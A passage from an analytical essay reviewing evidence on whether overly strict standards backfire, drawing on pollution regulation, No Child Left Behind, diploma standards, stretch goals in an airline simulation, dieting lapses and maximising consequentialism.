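Supporters of strict rules have this kind of case in mind when they say that regulation can force new technology. They argue that advance estimates of θ are too high because firms have no reason to look for cheaper methods until a rule obliges them to. A rule might push an industry to replace its old equipment, after which staying under the limit costs very little. In the worked example, if every firm's cost fell to a quarter of what it was, all of them would comply with a standard of 1 and average abatement would rise from 0.5 to 1.

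The cotton dust case only partly supports this. Viscusi does not say why dust levels in the mills were so far below the limit, and firms may buy new machinery for reasons largely unrelated to dust. The limit was also not an ideal standard. OSHA had set different limits for different stages of production, based on the danger and the cost of reducing it, and a stricter limit was possible, since many mills had dust levels below the one OSHA set. A limit of zero might have had a quite different effect.

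The form of a rule probably matters as well as its strictness. Many of OSHA's early rules specified equipment down to the spacing of handrail brackets. Viscusi argues that rules like these may discourage new approaches to safety, because a firm that invents a better machine guard is still in violation until the agency revises its rule. A strict limit on the amount of dust in the air, by contrast, lets firms choose how to meet it. If strict rules sometimes force new technology, they probably do so mainly when they set limits of this kind.

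### Evidence on strictness

Most field studies in this literature test the threat of a penalty, as the experiment with letters to state legislators did, rather than comparing a strict limit with a laxer one. Heyes lists American research on steel mills, pulp mills, nuclear power stations and oil spills, and says that all of it aims to find out how far violations fall when enforcement increases by a given amount.

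One estimate that does concern strictness comes from a study by Hilary Sigman (1998), reported by Cohen, of a ban on the legal disposal of used motor oil, under which people would have to reuse or recycle it. Sigman estimated that the ban would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than the disposal method the ban would remove. In the worked example, a firm that ignores the limit abates nothing, so even an absurdly strict limit can do no worse than having no limit. With used oil, people who evade the rule do something more harmful than they did before, so the outcome can be worse than with no rule. However, the finding is an estimate of what a ban would do, and it applies best to waste that people can easily get rid of without being seen.

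Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, modeled how governments choose standards. A stricter standard tempts more firms to cheat in their model, so the government has to spend more on policing it, and each further tightening costs more than the last. A government that wants the best for its citizens will therefore set stricter standards when the country is richer and laxer ones when its inspectors are more corrupt. International data on environmental regulation show both patterns.

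That is consistent with governments setting looser standards when they know they can't enforce strict ones. But people in richer countries may also want cleaner air and be more willing to pay for it, which would produce the first pattern even if governments weren't concerned about enforcement. The data also cover only the standards governments chose, not what happened to pollution when a government with weak enforcement chose a strict standard anyway.

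### Lower limits or larger fines

If a limit is too strict for the penalties behind it, the government can loosen the limit or raise the penalties. More than forty years after his paper with Zeckhauser, Viscusi puts most of the emphasis on the penalties. He is replying to E. Donald Elliott and Daniel Esty, who want the EPA to set limits at the lowest level of pollution that technology allows, whatever the cost. Viscusi objects that the last reductions could be enormously expensive and do little for the environment. He would keep limits at the level where removing one more unit of pollution costs as much as it is worth, and make the fines match the harm.

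The gap between fines and harm is large. Viscusi supposes that a violation leads to one expected death. If the EPA values preventing a death at $11 million when it designs its rules, the fine should also be $11 million, more than 26 times the total maximum fine he gives for the Clean Air Act. In one case, a pest control company received a $3,000 fine and three years' probation after two young children died from misapplied pesticide, but the person who applied it went to prison for six months.

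In the worked example with a flat fine, raising the expected fine from 0.25 to 1 would bring every firm up to a standard of 1. A government could do this by raising the fine itself or by inspecting more often, but inspections are expensive. Heyes cites a study of American coastal waters that estimated the cost of preventing the release of one more gallon of oil at $5.50, including $1.52 for extra Coast Guard patrols. Raising the fine is cheaper for the agency, which is why economists have often recommended it.

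Very large fines also have problems. Small firms may go bankrupt before they pay, so beyond some point raising the fine adds no deterrence. Inspectors make mistakes, so a fine large enough to deter every violator will sometimes ruin an innocent firm. Many agencies also rely on firms to report their own pollution. Heyes describes a model by John Livernois and C. J. McKenna in which higher penalties can increase pollution because they give firms a stronger reason to hide it.

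## Schools required to bring every pupil to proficiency

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a US federal law, required each state to bring all its pupils up to "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014. About three years before the deadline, most educators considered this goal unrealistic or impossible, according to The Century Foundation's *Graph*.

### Targets, groups and sanctions

The law used the share of pupils who scored at or above a pass mark as its proxy for a good education. States had to test pupils every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in grades 10 to 12, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *National Assessment of Title I* (2008). Under the statute, *Public Law 107-110* (2002), each state set a starting point from its 2001–02 results and raised the required share in equal steps to 100 per cent. The first increase had to come within two years, and each later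 one within three years of the last. For example, a state that began at 40 per cent could require 55 per cent in the second year, 70 in the fifth, 85 in the eighth and 100 in the eleventh.

A school that met the year's target made "adequate yearly progress". It had to do this in both subjects for its pupils as a whole, and again for poor pupils, each major racial and ethnic group, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English, unless a group was too small to give reliable figures. A school with five groups to report, counting the whole school as one, faced ten targets, and one miss was enough to fail. If it had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each target, and the chances were independent, it would meet all ten only 60 per cent of the time. (In practice a good year for one group tends to be a good year for the others, so the real figure would be higher.)

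Sanctions applied only to schools that received federal money for disadvantaged pupils. If a school missed its targets two years in a row, the district had to let pupils transfer to another public school. After a third year it also had to offer tutoring, and after a fourth it had to take "corrective action", such as replacing staff or bringing in a new curriculum. After a fifth it had to plan to reopen the school as a charter school, replace most of the staff, hand the school over to a private company or the state, or do some other "major restructuring".

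These penalties grew with the number of years a school failed, but not with how far it fell short.

Two exceptions softened this requirement. Under the first, usually called "safe harbour", a school could pass even if a group missed its target, provided the share of that group below the pass mark had fallen by a tenth since the previous year and the group had improved on another indicator, such as graduation. A group with 40 per cent below the pass mark, for example, had to reduce that to 36 per cent. A group that began with 60 per cent below and cut that share by a tenth every year would still have had 17 per cent below in 2014, but its school would never have failed because of it. The second exception spared schools where "almost every student" in each group was proficient, a phrase the statute does not define.

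States had even more freedom over the pass mark. Each wrote its own definition of "proficient" and could revise it later, so it could raise the share of proficient pupils by making the tests easier to pass.

### What happened as 2014 approached

Most national figures on failing schools come from the Center on Education Policy, a nonpartisan research group that collected results from the states. It first estimated that 38 per cent of schools had missed their targets in 2009–10, up from 33 per cent the year before (Education Week, 2011). Its estimate for 2010–11 was 48 per cent, or more than 43,000 schools, the highest rate since the law began but far below the 82 per cent that Education Secretary Arne Duncan had predicted. Duncan had hoped the warning would push Congress to rewrite the law, according to McNeil (2011) in *Duncan’s 82% NCLB Failure Prediction Way Off Base, New Data Show*.

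The National Center for Education Statistics' *Percentage and number of all public schools not making Adequate Yearly Progress* gives 2010–11 rates of 7 per cent for Wyoming, 11 per cent for Wisconsin and almost 90 per cent for the worst state. The table uses the Center on Education Policy's figures and includes a warning against comparing states directly, because their tests and yearly targets differed so much.

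A state could also change its failure rate quickly by changing its standards. Delaware lowered its targets after 60 per cent of its schools fell short in 2010, and the figure dropped to 17 per cent, as The Washington Times (2011) reported. Teaching can't have improved that much in a year. Tennessee raised its standards, and its share of failing schools rose from 29 to 49 per cent. So the law gave states a reason to lower their standards, but not all of them did.

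The high failure rate weakened one of the sanctions. Pupils at a failing school could transfer only to a school in the same district that the district had not also identified as failing, so as more schools failed, pupils had fewer schools to choose from. The high failure rate does not show, however, that schools were getting worse.

In the autumn of 2011, before the deadline, the Department of Education introduced waivers from parts of the law. The Bangor Daily News' *More schools fail to meet No Child Left Behind requirements* (2011) noted that the year's count of failing schools might be the last of its kind. More than forty states eventually got a waiver. One option under the waivers was to halve the share of pupils below the pass mark within six years, a cut of about 11 per cent a year, which is close to what safe harbour already required.

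In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the yearly tests but let states choose their own long-term goals. Most schools therefore never faced the 100 per cent standard with its penalties in force, and nobody knows for certain how they would have responded. *Establishing Achievable Goals* (Regenstein, Boer and Zavitkovsky, 2018) advised states on choosing their new goals.

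### Which pupils gained in Chicago

Researchers know much more about the early years. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, No Child Left Behind in 2002 and similar district rules in 1996. They compared fifth graders (aged ten or eleven) who took the tests after each reform with fifth graders from an earlier year who had similar third-grade scores. The earlier pupils' fifth-grade scores show roughly what the later pupils would have scored without the reform.

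After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The proficiency standard was also harder to meet in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that when it changed, teachers shifted their attention to pupils whose scores were near the new standard. Educators often call this "triage", after the sorting of emergency patients.

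Triage seems more likely than other explanations, which would have to account for scores rising among pupils in the middle but not at the bottom after two reforms six years apart. Still, the study uses test scores to infer where teachers put their effort, and something else may have changed between one year's pupils and another's. Part of the gain may also reflect practice for these particular tests, since schools had to do well on them.

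### Counting passes and demanding 100 per cent

The law demanded 100 per cent proficiency and also judged schools by how many pupils passed. These features have different effects, though people often blame this pattern on the demand for full proficiency.

Suppose a school has 100 pupils. Fifty already pass, 20 are 5 points short of the pass mark, 20 are 15 points short and 10 are 40 points short. An hour of extra tuition raises one pupil's score by one point.

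| Share required to pass | Fewest hours needed | Pupils who get extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 10 of those 5 points short |
| 70% | 100 | All those 5 points short |
| 90% | 400 | All those 5 or 15 points short |
| 100% | 800 | Everyone below the pass mark |

At the three lower targets, the cheapest plan leaves out the ten weakest pupils because the school gets credit only for passes. A pupil who starts 40 points short and gains 39 adds nothing to the school's figures. Replacing the targets with a payment for each extra pass would still leave the weakest pupils last in line.

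The 100 per cent target is the only one in the table that requires the school to help its weakest pupils. If the school can provide 800 hours of tuition, that target does more for them than any lower target.

A school with only 200 hours can't reach 100 per cent, or even 90. Under a flat penalty it might give up, as the hospital did when its managers chose to pay the fine. Safe harbour gives it an achievable target, since it now only has to reduce the number of pupils below the pass mark from 50 to 45. But the school can do that in the fewest hours by spending 25 on five of the pupils nearest to passing, which brings back the incentive to neglect the weakest.

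The evidence from Chicago suggests that weak pupils missed out because schools were judged by how many pupils passed. Weak pupils missed out after the 1996 reform, when there was no federal demand for 100 per cent proficiency, and again in 2002, when the deadline for meeting that demand was still twelve years away. If schools had taken the deadline seriously, some might have started early with their weakest pupils, who had the furthest to go. The government largely did not enforce the deadline, and schools may have expected this.

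Lowering the required share from 100 per cent would therefore not end triage, and lowering the pass mark would only change which pupils the school concentrates on. If the pass mark in the example fell by 30 points, the ten weakest pupils would be 10 points short and everyone else would pass, so the school would concentrate on those ten and have no reason to help the rest. A school judged on its pupils' average score would get the same credit for a point gained by any pupil, although it might favour those who are easiest to teach.

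### Gains in mathematics

The law as a whole seems to have done some good. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compared states that already had their own systems for holding schools accountable with states that did not. The law changed much less in the first group, so if scores in the second group rose further above their earlier trend, the difference is an estimate of the law's effect there. The scores came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that did not affect any school's penalties, so schools had little reason to game it.

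On this estimate, by 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' average maths score by 0.22 standard deviations (0.23 in the published version), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 59th percentile. Scores also rose near the bottom and top of the range. Eighth graders improved in maths too, particularly in groups that had been doing badly, but there was no sign of improvement in reading in either grade. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010), a companion paper that also looked at school finances and teaching, found that the maths gains were largest among younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds.

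These gains are hard to reconcile with a claim that the law made schools worse overall, but they are weak evidence about the effect of demanding 100 per cent proficiency. Both groups of states faced the same deadline, so comparing them largely cancels out any effect it had. And in 2007 most states' yearly targets were still well below 100 per cent, so any harm from an impossible standard would probably have come later.

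The gains near the bottom are compatible with the results from Chicago because the two studies cover different pupils. A state's weaker pupils include many who are not far below its pass mark, particularly where the pass mark is low. The weakest pupils in Chicago, a poor city, were probably much further behind. Schools can raise scores for pupils near the pass mark while doing nothing for those far below it.

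Maths gains could also have come at the expense of subjects outside the tests. Dee and Jacob (2011), in the published version of their first paper, mention critics who say that teachers took resources away from those subjects. Such a shift would be an example of the damage Campbell's law predicts, and it would not show up in maths and reading scores.

### Students who stop trying

A requirement for earning a high-school diploma applies to students rather than schools, and students can decide that meeting it isn't worth the effort. Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, works out how high such a requirement should be.

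In this model, employers see only whether somebody has a diploma, and they pay graduates and non-graduates according to what each group typically produces. Students therefore have no reason to learn more than the diploma requires, or to study at all if they don't want one. Each student weighs the extra pay graduates earn against the leisure lost to studying, and this determines the highest standard he or she is willing to meet. If the requirement rises above that standard, the student stops trying altogether.

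Let s be the standard, F(s) the share of students who won't meet it, and y₀ the productivity of a worker who made no effort at school. Average productivity is then (1 − F(s)) × s + F(s) × y₀. This has the same form as average abatement among polluting firms, except that students who give up still produce y₀ as workers.

Suppose that y₀ is 20 and that the highest standards students would meet are spread evenly from 20 to 100.

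| Standard | Share who graduate | Productivity of graduates | Average productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 40 | 35 |
| 60 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 25% | 80 | 35 |
| 100 | 0% | – | 20 |

Raising the standard from 40 to 60 is worthwhile even though a quarter of all students give up. Raising it again to 80 makes each graduate more productive but lowers average productivity across all students. At a standard of 100, nobody tries, so the diploma has no effect.

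In Costrell's model, an egalitarian policymaker will generally choose a lower standard, because the students who give up also end up poorest. If the policymaker values a 10 per cent rise in income equally for rich and poor, the best standard in the example falls from 60 to about 51. But the best standard does not always fall when students come to value leisure more, because this can leave fewer students close to giving up, so that a higher standard does less harm than before.

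Costrell also asks what would happen if employers could see exactly how much each person had learned. In the example, a student willing to reach 95 stops at 60 when that is all the diploma requires. With full information, extra learning would earn extra pay, and a student who fell short of 60 would still be rewarded for reaching 50. In the model, this raises average achievement if students differ as much as real ones probably do. If students were nearly alike, a single pass mark would raise it more, because policymakers could set the mark just below the point where students give up, making them work harder than they would freely choose to.

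These results depend on how employers treat people without a diploma. In Betts's (1998) model, from *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings*, students differ in ability, and a higher standard can raise the earnings of the least able as well as the most able. When the standard is very high, many capable people also lack a diploma, so employers think better of those without one. For example, if non-graduates who would each produce 20 are joined by an equal number who would each produce 30, employers who can't tell them apart pay them all 25. The least able gain 5 without learning more. An egalitarian might then prefer the stricter standard, the reverse of what Costrell found.

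Evidence from graduation tests supports only part of Costrell's model. In a footnote, he reports a 1992 study by Jonathan Jacobson, which used a long-running American survey of young people. Jacobson found that in states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation, students in the bottom fifth did better and those in the middle three fifths did worse.

The model predicts improvement at the bottom when a low standard rises a little, as in the step from 40 to 60. It doesn't predict the decline in the middle, since those students could presumably pass. Costrell replies that the losses were concentrated among college-bound students, whom the model leaves out because they have other reasons to work. Schools may have moved attention away from these students, as Chicago schools seem to have done with their weakest pupils. A minimum-competency test sets a low bar by design, so the study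 can't show whether students give up when the bar is very high.

A rise in failures would not settle this either. Betts and Costrell point out in a later paper that failures can increase in two ways. Some students may work as hard as before but miss the higher standard, while others stop working because the standard has risen, and only the second group learns less. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow students whose state made an existing exam harder and measure what they learned with a different test.

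## Managers given stretch goals and people who break their own goals

A goal is a kind of standard, set by a boss or by the person who has to meet it. In experiments, researchers can randomly assign people a hard or a moderate goal and ask them along the way how much they still care about reaching it. This makes it easier to tell people who give up from people who try and fail.

### The case for difficult goals

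Most of the evidence on goals favours hard ones. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, found that people do better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. Strategic Management Insight's *Locke and Latham’s Five-Principle Framework for Goal Setting*, a summary for managers, gives a correlation of 0.82 between goal difficulty and performance, as long as people had the ability to reach the goal. Differences in difficulty would then account for about two thirds of the differences in performance (0.82 squared).

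Besides ability, people need to be committed to the goal, which usually means they think it matters and believe they can reach it. They also need feedback to compare their progress with what the goal requires.

When the goals were impossible, the correlation fell to 0.11, which means that making a goal harder no longer made much difference. It doesn't mean that people did worse than they would have with an easy goal. They may have kept working at the limit of their ability, and the low correlation is at least as consistent with goals that had stopped helping as with goals that had started to do harm.

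In pooled results from 141 papers, the average benefit of setting a goal was about a third of a standard deviation, and difficult goals did particularly well. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports two field experiments with almost 4,000 students. Goals for a particular task, completing online practice exams, had large positive effects. These students set their own goals, so they could avoid impossible ones.

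Critics accept much of this but think enthusiasts play down the costs. In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues published "Goals gone wild", which led to a sharp exchange with Locke and Latham. The critics' reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), compares goal setting to a potent medication with systematic side effects as well as benefits.

Hard goals also help less as the task gets more complex, and few tasks are more complex than running a company. Yet many boards set "stretch goals", which a company can't reach just by working a little harder or smarter. The idea is that a target that seems unreachable forces people to look for entirely new methods.

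### A simulated airline

In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Gary, Yang and colleagues tested this idea with a business simulation that recreates People Express, a real airline. Players run the airline as a start-up for ten simulated years. Each quarter they decide how many aircraft to order, how many staff to hire, what fares to charge, how much to spend on marketing and how wide a service to offer. Growth is difficult because new staff take time to hire and train, so an airline that buys aircraft too quickly gives poor service, loses passengers and may go bankrupt. The simulation involves no luck, so any difference in results comes from the players' decisions.

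The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in 50 teams, of which 39 provided usable results. The second time, 59 university students played alone for small cash bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned each team or student a moderate or a stretch goal for total profit over the ten years. They based the moderate goal on the median result of earlier players who had simply tried to do their best, and the stretch goal on the 90th percentile. Participants played three rounds, and the results come from the third, by which time they knew the game.

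| | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | $60m | $315m | $144m | $820m |
| Mean profit | $113m | $144m | $149m | $359m |
| Median profit | $120m | $6m | $138m | $185m |
| Standard deviation | $113m | $219m | $114m | $533m |

Only 19 per cent of the teams and 13 per cent of the students with a stretch goal reached it. The journal publisher's press release, *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance* (INFORMS, 2017), puts the failure rate at about 80 per cent.

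Mean profit was higher under the stretch goal in both experiments, but none of the differences in means or medians was statistically significant. The managers' median profit was $6 million under the stretch goal and $120 million without it, but each group had only about 20 teams, and a test comparing the ranks of all the teams gave a p-value of 0.81. Among the students, the median was higher under the stretch goal. So there is no reliable evidence that stretch goals changed average performance in either direction. The effect on the spread of results was much clearer. In both experiments, profits varied far more under the stretch goal, with a long tail of very successful airlines.

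The failure rate is also less bad than it sounds, because the stretch goal was set at a level that only about one in ten of the earlier players, who were doing their best, would have reached. Among players given the goal, 13 to 19 per cent reached it. That is only about four successes in each experiment, and the earlier players may have had less practice, so the improvement doesn't mean much. But there is no sign in these results that the goal held back the best players.

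### How a few winners can hide a typical loss

Imagine ten firms that each earn $100 million in profit under a moderate goal. Under a stretch goal, two of them earn $600 million and the other eight earn $10 million. The average profit rises to $128 million, but the median falls to $10 million.

Whether this is an improvement depends on who owns the firms. An investor with shares in all ten is well ahead, but a family that owns one of them has an 80 per cent chance of losing $90 million a year. Gary and colleagues draw a similar distinction between venture capital funds, which can accept many failures to get one Amazon, and family businesses, which can't. They also suggest that stretch goals may be the only way to succeed in a winner-takes-all market.

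Books that recommend stretch goals tend to draw on companies that had already succeeded. In the example, a writer who visited only the two firms earning $600 million would conclude that stretch goals multiply profits by six.

The airline results partly fit this pattern. Among the students with a stretch goal, Gary and colleagues report that the top fifth averaged $953 million and the rest $120 million. (These figures imply an overall mean of about $287 million, not $359 million, so at least one of them must be wrong.) The $120 million can't fairly be compared with the average of $149 million under the moderate goal, because removing the best fifth from only one group lowers that group's average. Only the managers' medians show a loss for the typical participant, and that loss could well be due to chance.

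The researchers also divided mean profit by its standard deviation, a ratio that investors use to judge returns against risk. The ratio was lower under the stretch goal both for managers (0.66 against 1.00) and for students (0.67 against 1.31), and the difference among students was significant. This is their main evidence that stretch goals do harm. But the ratio counts a very large profit as risk, just as it does a bankruptcy. If the two winners among the ten firms earned $1.2 billion each instead of $600 million, the ratio would fall slightly, even though no firm would earn less.

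### Settling for less, or for survival

The evidence of drop-out is stronger than the evidence of lower profits. Before each round, the students answered questions about their commitment to the goal, scored from 0 to 10. At the start the two groups were about equal, at 5.4 with the stretch goal and 5.8 with the moderate one. Before the third round the scores were 4.0 and 6.1. Students who had fallen furthest short of their goal were the least committed to it. These students seem to have given up gradually, after two rounds of failure, whereas the polluting firms in the economists' models decide in advance.

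Gary and colleagues estimated what the students were actually aiming for by taking a weighted average of the official goal and the student's last result, with the student's commitment as the weight on the goal. A student with a commitment of 4 out of 10, a goal of $820 million and a last result of $185 million would be aiming for 0.4 × 820 + 0.6 × 185, or about $439 million. On average, the students with the stretch goal were aiming for $438 million, 47 per cent below the goal, and those with the moderate goal for $117 million, 18 per cent below. The formula assumes that people who lose commitment aim lower, so it can't prove that they do. But if it is roughly right, most of the students who gave up on $820 million were still aiming well above the moderate goal, unlike a firm that stops cleaning up altogether.

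The students with the stretch goal also changed a decision by more than 30 per cent from one quarter to the next more often than the others did, while smaller changes were about equally common in both groups. A drastic change may lead to a discovery or a blunder, which helps explain the wide spread of results. According to the researchers, players close to bankruptcy then stopped experimenting and focused on survival. Some went bankrupt anyway, and most of the others stayed barely solvent because their caution also kept them from finding a better strategy.

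The bonuses probably made this worse. Students earned $2 for each yearly goal they met from the third year to the ninth and $6 for meeting the final goal, but nothing for a near miss. Both groups were offered the same bonuses, although one group's goal was more than five times the other's. Since the goals were for cumulative profit, a student who fell far behind in the early years had little chance of catching up.

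A goal can be the right one to set even if it is missed. Young's *A theory of systematic goal deviation* models a planner who sets goals for a "doer" who would rather do less work but hates to fall short. If the two disagree strongly about how hard the doer should work, the planner's best goal is one that the doer will miss. This works only if the doer keeps caring about the shortfall, and the students' falling commitment suggests that many people stop caring.

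Others may cheat. *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with unmet goals were more likely to act unethically than people who were just trying to do their best. This was true whether or not money depended on the goal. Players of the airline simulation had little opportunity to cheat like this because the software calculated their profits.

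### One milkshake and a broken diet

Commitment declined over several rounds in the airline experiment, but with some personal rules a single lapse seems to be enough to undermine it. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Peter Herman and Janet Polivy, who have studied chronic dieters, or "restrained eaters", for more than forty years.

Polivy and Herman (2020), in *Overeating in Restrained and Unrestrained Eaters*, describe the typical experiment. Researchers give some participants a large milkshake, then ask everyone to taste and rate a food such as ice cream, and measure how much each person eats. After a 15-ounce milkshake, non-dieters ate less than they otherwise would have, but dieters ate more than dieters who had not had one.

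Herman and Polivy called this the "what the hell effect". The dieter reasons that there is no point in holding back once the diet is broken. A candidate whom voters already call a liar is in a similar position, but is responding to a penalty that other people impose. The ice cream adds as many calories after the milkshake as before it, so the dieter's own rule is the only standard by which the extra helping doesn't matter.

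A study by Knight and Boland suggests that the rule does matter. They gave people foods with the same number of calories and found that dieters ate more afterwards only if they regarded the food as forbidden. Dieters also ate more when they merely expected to have to eat something forbidden later. The effect has a physical limit, since dieters and non-dieters alike ate very little after 30 ounces of milkshake.

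The researchers in these experiments decide who drinks the milkshake, but not who is on a diet. People may diet because they find food unusually hard to resist, which could explain why they react differently. So the results are good evidence that a lapse leads dieters to eat more, but not that a stricter diet would make the lapse worse. Polivy and Herman also question what counts as overeating. In the original studies, some non-dieters who had no milkshake ate as much as 250 grams of ice cream between meals, so the non-dieters may have been the ones who overate.

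Later research supports the general idea better than the details. Polivy and Herman say that studies in everyday settings have confirmed many of the laboratory effects, and *Flexible or rigid control of eating scale* (2025) still lists a diet-breaking food among the things that lead dieters, but not other people, to abandon restraint. But in the 2022 experiment in *Effects of Mindset and Dietary Restraint on Attention Bias for Food*, dieters tended to eat more even without a milkshake, whereas dieters in some earlier studies had eaten less. The researchers suggest that food cues in an earlier task may have led them to eat more. A 2019 review, *Obesity and Eating Disturbance*, treats losing control over eating as something that happens regardless of how strictly a person tries to limit their eating.

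Two meta-analyses address related questions, though neither measures how much dieters eat after a lapse. *Priming food intake with weight control cues* pools experiments in which people saw reminders of weight control before eating. People with strong weight-control goals ate about a quarter of a standard deviation less after a reminder, though the confidence interval includes zero. When comparisons involving negative emotion were excluded, the reduction was 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.72). So keeping a goal in mind seems, if anything, to help dieters, at least before they have broken it. *Food‐Related Attentional Biases in Restrained Eaters* (Madan, 2026) pools studies of how dieters pay attention to food and suggests that they may be monitoring it on purpose.

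### Missing a deadline of one's own

Cochran and Tesser (1996) applied the idea to goals more generally. Their example is a student who accidentally went over a daily calorie limit and then ate some apple pie because the day's goal was already missed. *The What-The-Hell Effect*, a popular account of this research, says the effect occurs when a goal covers a short period, such as a day, and is about stopping something.

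*When goals are counterproductive* (Soman and Cheema, 2004) argues that people who break a goal can do worse than people who never had one. A Korean summary of the paper, *목표를 안세우는 것이 더 좋다고?* ("Is it better not to set goals?"), describes both experiments. In one, participants read an imaginary spending history with a savings goal and said how willing they would be to buy a concert ticket. People who had already overspent were the most willing, and people who would have broken their goal by buying the ticket were the least willing. The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers decided who had broken the goal, so the result can't be due to careless people being more likely to break it.

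The other experiment involved real work. Participants had 30 days to find the mistakes in a text. Soman and Cheema randomly assigned them to choose a personal deadline within the first 15 days, choose one between 15 and 30 days away, or set no deadline of their own.

| Personal deadline | Participants | Met it | Finished within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days | 35 | 10 (29%) | 22 (63%) |
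| After 15 to 30 days | 36 | 23 (64%) | 30 (83%) |
| None | 37 | – | 23 (62%) |

Of the 38 people who missed their own deadline, 19 (50 per cent) finished within the 30 days, compared with 62 per cent of those who never had a deadline. They also took longer and did less accurate work. But people decide for themselves whether to miss a deadline, so those who missed theirs would mostly be slow or busy people. They would do worse than a group that includes everybody even if the deadlines had made no difference. The gap in completion rates is also small enough to be due to chance.

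Comparing the whole groups is fairer, because the researchers formed them at random. People with an early deadline finished about as often as people with none, and people with a later deadline finished considerably more often than either. So a tighter deadline seems to have cancelled the benefit of having one, without leaving people worse off than if they had set no goal. This comes close to the comparison needed to show that a standard is perverse. The difference between early and late deadlines is about 20 percentage points, which is borderline statistically significant with groups this small, so it needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

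Lack of time does not explain the result very well. Everyone who missed an early deadline still had at least 15 days left, yet only 12 of those 25 people finished.

### Goals that collapse easily

Soman and Cheema blame all-or-nothing goals, under which a near miss counts as a failure. They give several reasons why such a failure might lead to worse performance later. People who think they have failed become less confident that they can succeed. They feel bad, and turn to something else that will cheer them up. And if holding back took effort, the failure may seem to mark the end of the period in which they had to make that effort, so the suppressed behaviour returns with more force. Under a graded goal, the same result could count as partial success. (People who demand perfection of themselves have made nearly every goal all-or-nothing.)

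A goal set over a short period is easier to break and leaves less time to make up for a lapse. Someone who keeps a daily rule on 95 per cent of days has about an even chance of breaking it within two weeks. Under a limit of 2,000 calories a day, a person who eats 2,300 on Monday has failed, but under a limit of 14,000 a week, they can make up the difference by eating 50 fewer calories on each of the other six days. Wikipedia's *Counterregulatory eating* says that weekly tracking and diets that allow small amounts of many foods can both weaken the what-the-hell effect.

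This complicates the common advice to break a large goal into small steps. *A field experiment on subgoal framing to boost volunteering* explains that small steps are less daunting but leave people less flexibility, and so more ways to fail. Someone who promises 200 hours of volunteering a year can take a week off and catch up later, while someone who promises four hours every week cannot.

Whether performance collapses also depends on the person. *How to motivate yourself and others?* (Schroeder and Fishbach, 2015) reviews research showing that bad news discourages beginners but can motivate people who are already committed. In one study that followed people trying to lose weight, beginners worked harder after success, and those who were further along worked harder after failure. In another, a charity sent letters saying either that it had raised half the money it needed or that half was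 still missing. People who had never given responded better to the first letter, and regular donors to the second. This suggests that a very demanding goal is most dangerous for newcomers, who fail most often and have the least reason to keep going.

The obvious remedy is to let people lower a goal that has become hopeless, but Gary and colleagues point out that a company that keeps adjusting its goals to match its results may end up with lower results. In *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools*, however, Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger found that goals were effective even though people could easily revise them. They had people set goals for an online task, some of them a few days in advance, and when the task began, they asked some of those who had set goals in advance whether they wanted to change them.

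## A morality that requires the best possible act

People can lower a savings goal or give up a diet if it turns out to be too hard, but they can't drop a moral obligation for that reason. Under maximising consequentialism, people must always choose the available act with the best consequences, and any other choice is wrong. On this view, someone who gives £100 to a fairly good charity has acted wrongly if the money would have done more good at another one.

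The best available act is by definition possible, so in that respect the standard is milder than the 100 per cent proficiency required of American schools. But hardly anyone could choose the best act every time, so over a whole life the standard works as an ideal one.

Most people think morality requires less than the best possible act. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The New Statesman (2022) traces the word to the Latin for paying out beyond what is due, and the idea partly to the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells a rich young man to keep the commandments and adds that if he wants to be perfect, he should give his wealth to the poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas later separated precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which are for the few able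 and willing to pursue a life of perfection.

Under maximising consequentialism, no act can go beyond duty. If two acts tie for best, a person may choose either, but neither goes beyond duty because neither is better than the other.

### From obligation to perfectionism

The philosopher Claire Benn (2018), in *The Enemy of the Good*, argues that requiring people to do what is best makes them less likely to do it. The argument starts from the sanctions, such as guilt, blame or punishment, that are appropriate when someone fails to meet an obligation. Nobody deserves a sanction just for not doing a supererogatory act, one that goes beyond duty. Failures also count for more than successes. One murder makes someone a murderer, however many people they have not killed, just as one false statement was enough to get a politician labelled a "liar".

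Benn disagrees with philosophers who infer that obligations take away people's freedom to do good by choice. Suppose someone has promised a friend a lift home. They might drive the friend because they fear the friend's anger, or because they promised and the friend has no other way home. A driver who is thinking of the friend's needs acts freely, even though refusing would be wrong. The claim that obligations spoil people's motives is a claim about human psychology, and it needs evidence.

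For that evidence Benn turns to psychological perfectionism, which means setting oneself excessively high standards and judging oneself harshly against them. A perfectionist thinks "my talk must be perfect", not just that it ought to be. Perfectionists also dwell on their mistakes, believe they deserve blame for them, and find hardly anything below the highest standard acceptable. Benn argues that in these ways they resemble people who believe morality requires the best possible act.

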